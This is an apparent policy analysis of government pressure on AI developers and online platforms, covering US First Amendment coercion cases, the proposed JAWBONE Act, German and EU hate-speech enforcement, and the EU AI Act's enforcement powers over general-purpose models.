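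No single factor decides a case. The Supreme Court called the factors "just helpful guideposts" for deciding whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat meant to punish or suppress speech. Justice Neil Gorsuch separately warned against treating them as a checklist. The appeals court had done roughly that when it considered Vullo's letters apart from the Lloyd's meeting and found them polite.

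### Why outsiders struggle to sue

The publishers, Backpage and the NRA all sued over government pressure on someone else. The Supreme Court made such suits much harder in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), four weeks after *Vullo*. In 2021 Biden administration officials had pressed social media companies to remove posts about Covid-19 that the officials considered false. One White House official, unhappy with Facebook, wrote, "Internally we have been considering our options on what to do about it." Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued many officials and agencies, and lower courts ordered several agencies to stop the pressure.

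The justices threw out that order by six votes to three, without deciding whether anyone had been coercive. They held that the plaintiffs lacked *standing*, the right to bring a case. Plaintiffs must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can fix. Because these plaintiffs wanted an order against future pressure, they also had to show that the injury was likely to happen again.

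The plaintiffs could not show that government pressure caused the restrictions on their posts, because the platforms had their own rules and had been removing similar posts before the White House got involved. Each plaintiff needed to connect a particular official's pressure on a particular platform to a later restriction on that plaintiff's own posts. Jill Hines, a healthcare activist, came closest, but Facebook had begun restricting her posts before most of its contact with the officials. The pressure had also largely ended by the time she sued in 2022, and the platforms could have kept the same rules even if a court had barred further pressure.

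Sperry (2024) concluded in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?* that, in practice, only the companies themselves may be able to challenge such pressure. Someone suing for past losses would not have to predict future pressure. But the Supreme Court has refused to let people sue federal officers for damages over First Amendment retaliation, most recently in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022). The NRA could seek damages from Vullo only because she worked for a state.

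AI customers would face the same obstacles. Suppose a security firm was left out of the restricted preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June 2026. It would need evidence that an official had kept it off the list and that this was likely to happen again. OpenAI might have chosen other partners anyway, and the preview was so short that the firm would probably have had access to the model before a judge read its complaint. Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June export order, could at least point to the order as the clear cause of its loss.

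### The ruling on immigration apps

In April 2026 two plaintiffs overcame these obstacles, mainly because officials had boasted about their actions. Kassandra Rosado ran a Facebook group in which nearly 100,000 people shared sightings of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents around Chicago. Techdirt's *Court To Bondi* (2026) reports that Facebook's moderators had removed only five of the group's many thousands of posts and comments, and had told Rosado that these did not count against the group. The other plaintiff, Kreisau Group, made Eyes Up, an app for storing and viewing videos of ICE operations.

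In October 2025 the activist Laura Loomer complained online about the group to Attorney General Pam Bondi and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem. Facebook disabled it two days later, and Bondi announced the same day that Facebook had acted "following outreach" from the Justice Department. Noem praised the department's leadership and promised to prosecute people who published agents' identities. Bondi also told Fox News that the department had approached Apple about ICE-tracking apps, and Apple removed Eyes Up from its App Store.

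Judge Jorge Alonso ruled on 17 April that the plaintiffs were likely to win. According to excerpts in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, Alonso relied on Posner's opinion and found that Bondi and Noem had "demanded, rather than requested" the removals and had hinted that the companies could face prosecution. *Murthy* was less of an obstacle because Facebook and Apple had found that the group and the app complied with their rules, and changed their minds only after officials contacted them.

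*Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 5 May 2026) prohibits any "formal or informal" action to pressure Facebook or Apple over the group or the app. It also requires government lawyers to tell both companies about the order, so that neither keeps complying with a demand officials can no longer make. Bondi and Noem had both left office by the time it was issued.

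The government did not appeal the injunction. The usual 60-day deadline passed in July, and the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi* shows no appeal up to 22 October. On 4 August, Alonso refused to dismiss the case, which was still continuing in October.

The win may not restore either service. In *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman points out that a judge cannot make Facebook or Apple bring them back, because the companies have their own right to choose what they carry. He thinks the government had already won by keeping both services offline for months.

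A coercion claim would be harder to win against officials who keep quiet about the pressure they apply. The developer of another app, ICEBlock, sued in Washington over its removal from the App Store, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*. Government lawyers, citing *Murthy*, replied that Apple could have removed the app for its own reasons.

### Applying the factors to Anthropic and OpenAI

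An AI developer that sues over government pressure it faced avoids most of the problems the plaintiffs had in *Murthy*, because it knows what officials told it and why it complied, but it still has to show that they coerced it. The table applies the four factors to officials' calls to Anthropic on 12 June 2026, before the export order, and to the request later that month that OpenAI limit the launch of GPT-5.6.

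| Factor | Calls to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Points to coercion: a reported 90-minute deadline to take two models down | Unclear: officials asked for a staggered release, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned OpenAI not to go ahead without more approvals | The exact words, which neither side has published |
| Regulatory power | Points to coercion: the Commerce Department could restrict the models, and did so that afternoon | Mixed: the two White House offices could not stop the launch, but Lutnick had a means of trying | Who made the first call to Anthropic, and whether Lutnick's call to OpenAI was part of the White House request |
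| The company's reaction | Points away: Anthropic left both models running | Mixed: OpenAI complied with a process it disliked, and called this the strongest path to a wider release | Internal messages showing what executives feared |
| Mention of consequences | Unknown for these calls, though the White House says it had threatened export controls in an earlier dispute | None reported | Notes or recordings of the calls |

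Anthropic's refusal would not defeat a coercion claim, since Posner held that a threat can be unlawful even if the target ignores it. The order that followed does not prove there was a threat, because officials can impose a penalty they never mentioned. But a 90-minute deadline from a government that can enforce it is hard to describe as persuasion. If a caller also mentioned export controls, the calls were probably coercive.

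Coercion is sometimes lawful. Regulators often tell companies to fix a danger or face an order, and the law would work badly if they had to issue the order without warning. If the Commerce Department had the power to restrict Fable 5 and meant only to stop hacking, threatening to use that power was ordinary enforcement. If export law did not cover people using a model over the internet, the threat was improper because officials had no right to carry it out. Even then, Anthropic could bring a First Amendment claim only if officials were also trying to suppress or punish speech.

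The evidence of coercion in OpenAI's case is weaker. Officials get little protection from the word "request", since Dart used it too. OpenAI's best argument would be about context, since Lutnick spoke to Sam Altman soon after the order against Anthropic. In *Vullo*, the justices read the regulator's polite letters in light of what she had said earlier at the Lloyd's meeting.

But Vullo had earlier threatened the same industry that received her letters, while Lutnick's earlier order was against a different company over a different model. If an order against one company turned every later request to a competitor into a threat, officials who enforced rules against one company could no longer ask its competitors for cooperation. A court would probably want evidence connecting the order to the request, such as a remark about Anthropic during the call or a message in which an OpenAI executive feared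 the same treatment. In the NRA's case, the chairman of Lockton, an insurance broker, had privately told the group that his company was leaving to avoid "losing [its] license". Nothing comparable has emerged from OpenAI, so the public evidence does not show that officials coerced it.

### Is a model speech?

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately in *Vullo* to stress that coercion by itself does not violate the First Amendment. A health inspector who threatens to close a dirty restaurant coerces the owner, but the threat has nothing to do with anyone's speech. Jackson's point matters more for AI than for books or Facebook groups, because those are obviously speech. An AI company would have to show that releasing a model is speech, that the model's answers are speech, or that officials were punishing the company for something it had said.

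The closest precedents come from an earlier dispute over export controls. In the 1990s the government required a licence to publish encryption software online, because foreigners could download it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged the rule, and in 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in California held that his source code was speech and the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on it. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules, so *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* is not binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

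That protection has limits because code also makes computers do things. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech. It still upheld an order against posting the program, because the order targeted what the program did rather than anything it expressed.

A model's weights are a harder case than source code because nobody can read billions of numbers to learn what a programmer thinks. But researchers do study published weights and learn from them, so a company that posts them for anyone to download has a reasonable argument under *Junger*. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their weights private and sold access to a service, which looks much less like publishing.

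The answers look more like speech, since most are text. A developer can argue that it shapes them through training, much as an editor shapes a newspaper. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that platforms express themselves when they choose which posts to show, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether this would still hold if a company left the judgement to an AI system. A developer can also argue that users have a right to receive information, whoever or whatever wrote it.

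The counter-argument is that a chatbot is a product. No one at the company chooses the words of an answer or knows what it will be, and manufacturers usually have to follow safety rules even if their products produce text. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of Florida took this view seriously in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit by a mother who blames a chatbot for her teenage son's suicide. Conway was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She let product liability claims continue where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed, though she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court decided the question.

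Courts have answered parts of this question in other recent rulings. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election content, in a case brought by a man who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris. That ruling protected a person's speech made with AI, while Alonso's protected an app because of the videos people shared through it. The two 2026 decisions on the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic differed on whether officials had punished the company's public statements, which are speech whatever the status of its models.

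These cases are best read as making protection depend on why officials act. If an official threatened OpenAI because ChatGPT criticised the president, the official would be targeting a message, and a court would probably find a violation without needing a general theory of AI speech. A threat meant to stop a model from writing working attack programs would target what those programs do. The June order was reportedly issued because of a risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models, which is also a concern about function rather than message.

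A First Amendment challenge to the June order would still have some chance. When a rule aimed at something else restricts speech, courts usually ask whether it serves an important interest and whether it restricts much more speech than necessary. An order that shut off a general-purpose chatbot for everyone, mostly to prevent a small share of its answers, looks weak on the second point. But judges give the government leeway on national security. In *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), the Supreme Court assumed that a law forcing the sale of TikTok affected speech but unanimously upheld it because of the data China could collect.

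### If a model is not speech

Even without a First Amendment claim, a company can argue that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them, denied it due process, or violated the Administrative Procedure Act. All of these arguments are much stronger against an order than against a request.

Officials need legal authority to forbid a launch, but not to ask a company to delay one. Because such a request doesn't rely on a statute, there may be no limit for a court to enforce. The company can argue that the request was in effect an order, but it then has to prove that officials coerced it.

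Due process requires the government to give fair notice and usually a hearing before it takes someone's property or liberty. A company that delays its own product has, at least on paper, given up the sales voluntarily. OpenAI might have lost a lot of money by waiting until July, but no official had formally taken anything from it.

The Administrative Procedure Act exempts most export-control decisions. It generally lets courts review other agency decisions only once they are final. A final decision must settle the agency's position and have legal consequences, and a request to wait two weeks does neither. Courts sometimes review "guidance" that an agency treats as binding, as the D.C. Circuit did in *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000). The voluntary testing framework of August 2026 might qualify if officials applied it to every developer as a condition of release, but a phone call to one chief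 executive probably would not.

Officials can therefore get a delay by asking for it, even when they might be unable to defend an order for the same delay in court. *The JAWBONE Act* (Calvert, 2026) makes a similar comparison for censorship. When a legislature restricts speech, everyone can read the statute and someone can challenge it promptly, whereas informal pressure has no text to read.

### The JAWBONE Act

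In June 2026 Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the Justice Against Weaponized Bureaucratic Overreach to Networked Expression Act, or JAWBONE Act. In *Wyden, Cruz Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights*, published by Wyden's office, Cruz blames the Biden administration for pressing platforms over vaccines and elections, while Wyden calls President Trump's threats over late-night television the most blatant example.

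The proposed JAWBONE Act would make it unlawful for federal agencies and employees to coerce, or try to coerce, a broadcaster, an online service or "a provider of an artificial intelligence system" into taking a "content action". Masnick and Gellis's *Jawboning stories* quotes this wording and explains that people who believe officials censored them could sue under the new law, request limited evidence from the government early in the case, and continue the case after the officials leave office. According to Reason's *Bipartisan JAWBONE Act Targets Government Censorship Threats* (2026), they could claim damages even if the attempted censorship failed. The article also reports that agencies would have to send Congress certain communications with companies.

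These changes would help with some of the problems in *Murthy*. Damages would compensate people for past censorship, so they would not have to show that more was likely. Early access to evidence could reveal which official called which company. But Congress cannot abolish the constitutional requirement of standing, so plaintiffs would still have to show that the pressure, rather than the company's own judgement, caused their harm. Mike Masnick, who broadly supports the bill, doubts that early evidence would have changed the outcome of *Murthy*, because the plaintiffs got a great deal of it and still lost.

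The bill leaves officials free to persuade, and its text acknowledges that not all government communication with a speech platform is coercive. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of Support for JAWBONE* (2026), Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, praised the bill for preserving space for "legitimate and restrained government engagement". CAISI could therefore keep asking developers for early access.

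The bill names AI providers and so treats them as intermediaries for speech, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Endorses Bipartisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* notes. It would clearly help if an official used threats to make a developer change what its chatbot says about politics. It would probably do less about requests like the one to OpenAI. "Content action" naturally describes removing a post or altering an answer, and a developer would have to persuade a court that it also covers delaying a whole model because of its hacking ability. If the requirement to disclose communications covered such requests, it might be more useful, because it could reveal what Lutnick told Altman.

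By early December, there was no public sign that either chamber had voted on the bill. If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, it lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

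## What pressure on online platforms showed

Governments asked Facebook, YouTube and Twitter to delete posts years before they asked AI companies to delay models. Some of those requests became law and others stayed informal, and enough time has passed to see what many of them achieved.

### Germany's tests and the law that followed

In 2015, as racist posts spread online, the German justice ministry formed a task force with Google, Facebook and Twitter. The companies promised to review most reported posts within 24 hours and delete those that broke German law. They faced no penalty for breaking the promise, but it had a deadline and a published standard, and the government paid an organisation called jugendschutz.net to check whether they kept it.

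Its staff searched for criminal posts, such as Holocaust denial and Nazi symbols, and reported them from ordinary accounts with no link to the organisation. A week later, they used privileged channels, such as a direct email contact, to report whatever was still online. The companies did badly in the first full test, in summer 2016. In November, Justice Minister Heiko Maas said the checks would continue until March and threatened legal measures if removal rates stayed low, according to *Germany* (2016), a news report on Phys.org.

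The second test, in early 2017, used 180 criminal posts per company. The results come from jugendschutz.net's *Löschung rechtswidriger Hassbeiträge bei Facebook, YouTube und Twitter* (2017).

| | Removed after an ordinary user's report, 2016 | Removed after an ordinary user's report, 2017 | Removed after all reports, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Facebook | 46% | 39% | 93% |
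| Twitter | 1% | 1% | 100% |

Maas's threat worked on at most one of the three companies. Facebook's rate fell by seven points, though that could be chance with so few posts. But the last column suggests that all three companies were able to find and delete these posts. When the complaint came from an organisation that ministers were listening to, Facebook removed 88% of the criminal posts it had earlier left up.

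In May 2017 Germany's governing parties introduced the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG). Their bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Rechtsdurchsetzung in sozialen Netzwerken* (2017), cited the three companies' 2017 removal rates for ordinary reports as evidence that voluntary promises had helped but were not enough. It gave platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal posts and seven days to remove other illegal ones. Parliament passed the law with some changes in June, and it took full effect in January 2018. Companies that systematically mishandled complaints faced fines of up to €50 million, according to HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin.

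YouTube had done most of what the government asked, but it became subject to the same law as Twitter. A statute can't easily exempt one company because it cooperated. But a company that expects a law whatever it does has less reason to cooperate beforehand.

The first figures did not support critics' fear that platforms would delete anything doubtful because a fine could cost millions and deleting a comment costs almost nothing. Facebook removed 21.2% of the posts that people reported under the law, and Twitter removed 10.8%. These rates are not comparable with those in the table, because ordinary users report many legal posts. The Counter Extremism Project's *Germany's NetzDG* concluded that the law had not forced companies to "take down, ask later". The best-known fine, €2 million against Facebook in 2019, was for under-reporting complaints, not for leaving posts up.

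A later study by the think tank The Future of Free Speech, *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), is more worrying. It collected about 1.3 million comments from 60 large pages and channels in Germany, France and Sweden, and checked which disappeared within two weeks. Legal experts found that 99.7% of the deleted German comments on Facebook and 98.9% of those on YouTube were legal. Both shares were higher than in France or Sweden, and the think tank suggested that fear of NetzDG fines might be the reason.

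However, its researchers could not tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter had deleted each comment, and some of the deleted comments were spam. German comments on Facebook disappeared only half as often as French ones, which is hard to explain if fear of German fines drove the deletions.

### The EU code: rates that rose and then fell

In May 2016 the European Commission agreed a similar code with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. The companies promised to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and to remove it where necessary. The Commission had campaign groups and a few public bodies send in reports for about six weeks at a time, and published the results. After the first round, Justice Commissioner Věra Jourová warned the companies that they would have to improve quickly if they wanted to show that legislation was unnecessary.

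| Results published | Reported posts removed | Reports reviewed within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 28% | 40% |
| June 2017 | 59% | 51% |
| January 2018 | 70% | 82% |
| February 2019 | 72% | 89% |
| June 2020 | 71% | 90% |
| October 2021 | 63% | 81% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% |
| April 2026 (new method) | 61% | 58% |

The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Conduct on Hate Speech on line* (2019) credited the code with "quick progress", which was fair at the time. But average removal rates didn't reflect the large differences between companies. According to the Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022), Facebook's removal rate rose from 28% in the first round to 88% in 2020 and then fell to 69%, while Twitter's never reached 50%.

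Removals may have declined because companies could no longer prevent legislation by scoring well. The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act, its general law on online platforms, in December 2020, a few months before the first round in which removals dropped. This explanation is a guess based on the timing, and the mix of companies and reporting organisations also changed between rounds.

The companies may also have tried harder during the monitoring rounds because the Commission told them roughly when each one would take place. A participant quoted in Michalon's *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (2025) said that "no one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" during the tests. Some of the campaign groups ran unannounced rounds, and Michalon found that platforms mostly removed posts faster during the official ones. The share of posts removed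 differed less. In a 2021 unannounced check by INACH (2021), a network of groups that monitor online hate, companies removed 60.5% of reported posts, against 62.8% in the official round.

The Commission then cancelled its 2023 and 2024 rounds while it rewrote the code, but INACH kept testing. INACH's *Monitoring Report 2023* (2023) found that Facebook removed 29% of the posts that INACH's members reported as ordinary users in 2023, and *Monitoring Report 2024* (Berecz and Hofacker, 2024) put the rate at 37% the next year. Official testing resumed in late 2025, and the rate rose to 60%, according to INACH's *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026). This rise is weaker evidence than it seems that official tests change behaviour, because the same report found that Facebook removed only 35.5% of posts reported through its channel for trusted partners, down from 72% in 2024. Different groups also took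 part each year, so some of these swings probably come from what they chose to report.

None of these figures measures wrongful removals. The reporting groups sent in only posts they considered illegal, so a platform that deleted every reported post without reading it would score 100%. In 2022 Facebook disagreed with 15.5% of the reports it received. If Facebook was right every time, the correct removal rate was 84.5%, and a higher rate would have meant removing some posts wrongly.

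The Commission's evaluators saw "no sign of over-removal" in the 2019 results, according to eucrim. Platforms also distinguished between types of posts, removing 70% of calls for murder or violence in 2022 but only 59% of posts that used defamatory words or pictures. This evidence covers only the posts that the groups reported. In the first three months of 2019, Facebook received 1.1 million appeals over hate-speech decisions worldwide and restored 130,000 posts or other items. The number of wrongly deleted posts whose authors never appealed is unknown.

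In January 2025 the Commission brought a revised code under the Digital Services Act. Signing remains voluntary, but independent auditors now check every year whether the largest platforms keep their promises, and the code serves as a benchmark for their legal duty to reduce risks. If a platform refuses to take part without a good explanation, the Commission may hold the refusal against it in an investigation. Breaches of the act can bring fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

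Arguments over the numbers have continued under the new status. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026) notes that only 241 of the 362 reports sent to TikTok were valid. Every tested company except X, formerly Twitter, told the Commission that a significant share of the reports it received were disputed or mistaken, according to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026).

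### The White House and Facebook in 2021

In the first half of 2021, Biden administration officials repeatedly asked Facebook to remove or restrict posts, including some jokes, that discouraged people from getting vaccinated against Covid-19. In July, President Biden said of social media platforms, "They're killing people." A few days later, the White House communications director said the administration was reviewing the law that protects platforms from lawsuits over users' posts.

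Two years later, the House Judiciary Committee, under its Republican chair Jim Jordan, obtained and released Facebook's internal messages. In July 2021 Nick Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs, had asked colleagues why Facebook had earlier removed claims that the virus was man-made. One replied, "Because we were under pressure from the administration and others to do more", and added that the company shouldn't have done it. Clegg also wrote that Facebook had "bigger fish" to fry with the administration, such as data flows. Europe's top court had struck down the main agreement for sending personal data to the United States, and Facebook needed the US government to negotiate a new one. Facebook's executives therefore had reason to consider data flows even if no official mentioned them.

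The messages are weaker evidence than they first appear that White House pressure led Facebook to ban the man-made claims. Facebook banned them in February 2021, less than three weeks after Biden took office, and said it had consulted the World Health Organization, so the "others" in the reply may have mattered more than the White House. Much clearer evidence that the pressure had an effect came in August, when staff wrote that leadership had asked for tougher options on misinformation because of continued criticism from the administration.

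In August 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Facebook's parent company, Meta, wrote to Jordan that officials had "repeatedly pressured" his teams for months, according to PBS's *Zuckerberg says the White House pressured Facebook to ‘censor’ some COVID-19 content*. DW's *Zuckerberg* (2024) reported that he called the pressure wrong but said the final decisions had been Facebook's own. He had an interest in pleasing Jordan's party shortly before an election, so his regret is weaker evidence than the messages from 2021.

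By then the argument was about censorship and had little to do with vaccines. Mace (2024), a Republican member of Congress, cited the letter in asking the White House to disclose any other "information suppression campaigns". In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, and Zuckerberg described government pressure for censorship as part of the background. He might have ended it anyway, with Donald Trump about to return to office. But officials' private pressure on Facebook to do more against false claims gave the company a respectable reason to cut back that work.

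### ICEBlock and Jimmy Kimmel

Republicans had complained loudly about the pressure on Facebook, yet officials in the second Trump administration used similar methods in 2025. That summer, they publicly criticised ICEBlock, an iPhone app that let people report sightings of immigration agents. The criticism seems mainly to have drawn attention to the app. It rose up the App Store charts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Pulls ICE-Tracking Apps on Justice Department’s Urging*.

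On 2 October the Justice Department contacted Apple directly, "demanding they remove" ICEBlock, according to Attorney General Pam Bondi, and Apple removed the app the same day. Apple said it had acted on information from law enforcement about safety risks. MacStories' *Apple Removes ICEBlock and Similar Apps From the App Store* quotes both statements. Safety may have been Apple's real reason, because a gunman had attacked an immigration office in Dallas eight days earlier, and officials said he had searched for apps of this kind. But Apple had approved ICEBlock and kept it in the App Store through months of public criticism. Apple also removed similar apps, as 404 Media's *ICEBlock Owner After Apple Removes App* reported, although the demand Bondi described concerned only ICEBlock.

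The developer, Joshua Aaron, sued in December, and his lawyer told NPR that Bondi's boast was an admission of coercion (Michigan Public, 2025). A different judge later found that Bondi had probably coerced Apple over another app. Already installed copies of ICEBlock kept working but would eventually fail without updates, according to IBTimes UK's *ICE-Tracking App Pulled From Apple Store Triggers Free Speech Lawsuit*.

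Speaking on a podcast on 17 September 2025, Brendan Carr, chair of the Federal Communications Commission, criticised Jimmy Kimmel, who hosts a late-night show on ABC, for comments about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," Carr said, and he suggested that broadcasters act on Kimmel or his commission would have more work to do. Within hours Nexstar, which owns many of the local stations that carry ABC, said it would stop showing the programme, and ABC suspended it indefinitely.

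Carr's commission licenses local stations, and Nexstar needed its approval for a $6.2 billion takeover of another broadcaster. Nexstar said it had made the decision on its own, without speaking to the commission beforehand. That doesn't rule out the influence of government pressure, because Carr had already said in public what he wanted.

Kimmel returned to ABC six days after his suspension. Viewers had cancelled subscriptions to services owned by ABC's parent, Disney, hundreds of performers had protested, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had compared Carr's words to a mobster's. Nexstar kept the show off its stations for three more days. Suspending Kimmel had looked like the safer choice on the Wednesday, but by the weekend the backlash had made it damaging. Apple faced no comparable backlash for removing ICEBlock, a free app, which was still missing from the App Store when Aaron sued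 two months later.

### Who gives in, and to what

A company gives way most easily when refusing could hurt it and complying would mostly hurt someone else. Facebook lost little by deleting a user's joke, as did Apple by dropping Aaron's app. Disney's reversal fits this explanation, since its own customers made compliance harmful to the company. So does Anthropic's apparent willingness in September 2026 to make British testers wait. But a developer asked to delay a flagship model loses sales every day, so it has a reason to argue. OpenAI complained publicly in June 2026, while Apple never publicly objected to Bondi's demand.

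Whether informal pressure turns into law depends partly on whether such a law is possible. Pressure was a first step towards a law in Germany, where the posts in the tests were already crimes and parliament only had to make platforms act on them. In the United States, it gave officials a way around the First Amendment, which would almost certainly have blocked a law against vaccine jokes or Kimmel's monologue.

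Requests to AI companies can be of both kinds. Congress could probably require safety tests before a model's release, so asking for them is closer to the German case. If an official asked a developer to change what its chatbot says about the president, that would be closer to the American cases.

### How far a model resembles a post

Deleting a post silences its author, who usually has no part in the talks between the platform and the government. When officials ask a developer to hold back a model, the developer takes part in the talks about its own product. That makes the free-speech objection weaker for models, but it doesn't disappear, since the businesses left off the list for the GPT-5.6 preview had no part in the talks either.

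The larger difference is in which mistakes can be corrected. A platform can restore a wrongly deleted post, as Facebook did 130,000 times in three months, although the post may return too late to matter. A developer can likewise release a delayed model later, but it can't recall published weights, and copies of them will keep working without updates, whereas copies of ICEBlock would eventually stop. This is a good argument for being quicker to ask a developer to delay a model than to ask a platform to delete a post. The argument is weaker when the developer can still switch the model off, although doing so wouldn't undo an attack already carried out with the model's help.

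Content moderation is also much easier to measure. The sponsors of NetzDG estimated that German users sent platforms at least 500,000 complaints a year, so a tester could report 180 posts and calculate a rate. A leading AI company releases a handful of important models a year, and each is different. Officials could still publish simpler measures, such as how many days testers had with a model and whether the company fixed what they found. Companies would probably improve on whatever officials counted, as the platforms did, but they might not improve on anything else.

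German legislators could pass NetzDG quickly because anyone could read the standard and see which platforms had missed it. American officials keep both the AI testing framework and the results for advanced models private, so if a developer did badly, Congress would have no figure like Twitter's 1% removal rate to cite.

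## Escalation steps written into law: the EU, China, California and New York

An American company that refuses a federal request has to guess what officials will do next. In the European Union, it can check the AI Act, which lists the Commission's powers over general-purpose models and the fine for defying them. China also has written escalation steps, which end with officials suspending a service. The frontier AI laws in California and New York set duties and fines, but neither lets officials stop a release.

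### From a code of practice to a recall

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025. Those with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce *systemic risks*, the Act's term for large-scale harms, such as help with biological weapons or a model acting outside human control. For the first year, the Commission could not punish providers who neglected these duties. It relied on a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which sets out one way to comply.

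Signing the code has practical benefits. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the Commission promises in its guidelines to place more trust in signatories and says other providers should expect more questions. The Commission must also consider a company's promises under the code when it sets a fine. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, while Meta did not.

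The Commission's AI Office starts with "technical compliance dialogues", which the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes as "a first tool of choice". If talking is not enough, the Commission has four formal powers:

1. It can demand information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the demand must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.
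2. It can evaluate the model, either because the information was insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets it appoint outside experts and ask for source code. Procedural rules from July 2026 extend this to the model's weights and to every level of access that the provider's own employees have.
3. It can require the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, under the European Commission's *Article 93*.
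4. It can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. The €15 million figure matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The Act calls the first three of these "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider for ignoring any of them. This makes them much closer to binding orders than to anything the White House asked of OpenAI in June 2026.

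Before using any of the first three powers, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the provider breaks the commitment, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the July rules. Anthropic's bargain with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in June was similar, except that a company in the EU would have a formal decision it could challenge in court.

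The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. Dialogue is optional, and Article 93 requires an earlier evaluation only for measures to reduce a risk, not for a withdrawal. In an emergency, the July rules let the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings. To do so, it needs preliminary evidence that the provider broke the Act, and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. A dangerous model whose provider had complied with the Act would therefore be hard to stop this way.

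The emergency power may also be open to challenge. It appears in the Commission's own procedural rules, not in the Act's articles on these models. Those articles require the Commission to write "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fines, and a company could argue that a ban on selling its model goes beyond that.

A provider facing a fine sees the Commission's preliminary findings, has at least 21 days to answer them, and can ask to see the file. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. For other measures, Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that the Act borrows the safeguards of EU product law. These safeguards normally give a company ten working days to respond before an order, but officials can skip this step in urgent cases. Anthropic might therefore have had little more warning in Brussels than it got in Washington, though officials would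 have had to state their exact grounds in writing.

### The AI Office's first four months

The Commission's powers began on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, the AI Office sent its first formal demands, titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them.

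Most of those letters were about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that some went to developers that had not answered informal questions. Developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Virkkunen did not send these questions to all of these developers, because her staff had already been in close talks with some.

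In EU competition law, a company may ignore a "simple request" but may not give a misleading reply. The AI Office seems to have borrowed this idea. Euractiv reports that if a company ignores the first request, the Commission can send a second, and the company risks a fine for silence only if it ignores that one too. Article 101 of the AI Act does not mention a second request, so officials appear to have added this lenient step themselves.

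The AI Office has gone further with OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacking incidents they disclosed in July. Both companies told the Commission before telling the public, and later handed over documents voluntarily. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026) summarises the Euronews report in *'AI must remain under human direction'*.

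On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or delay until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

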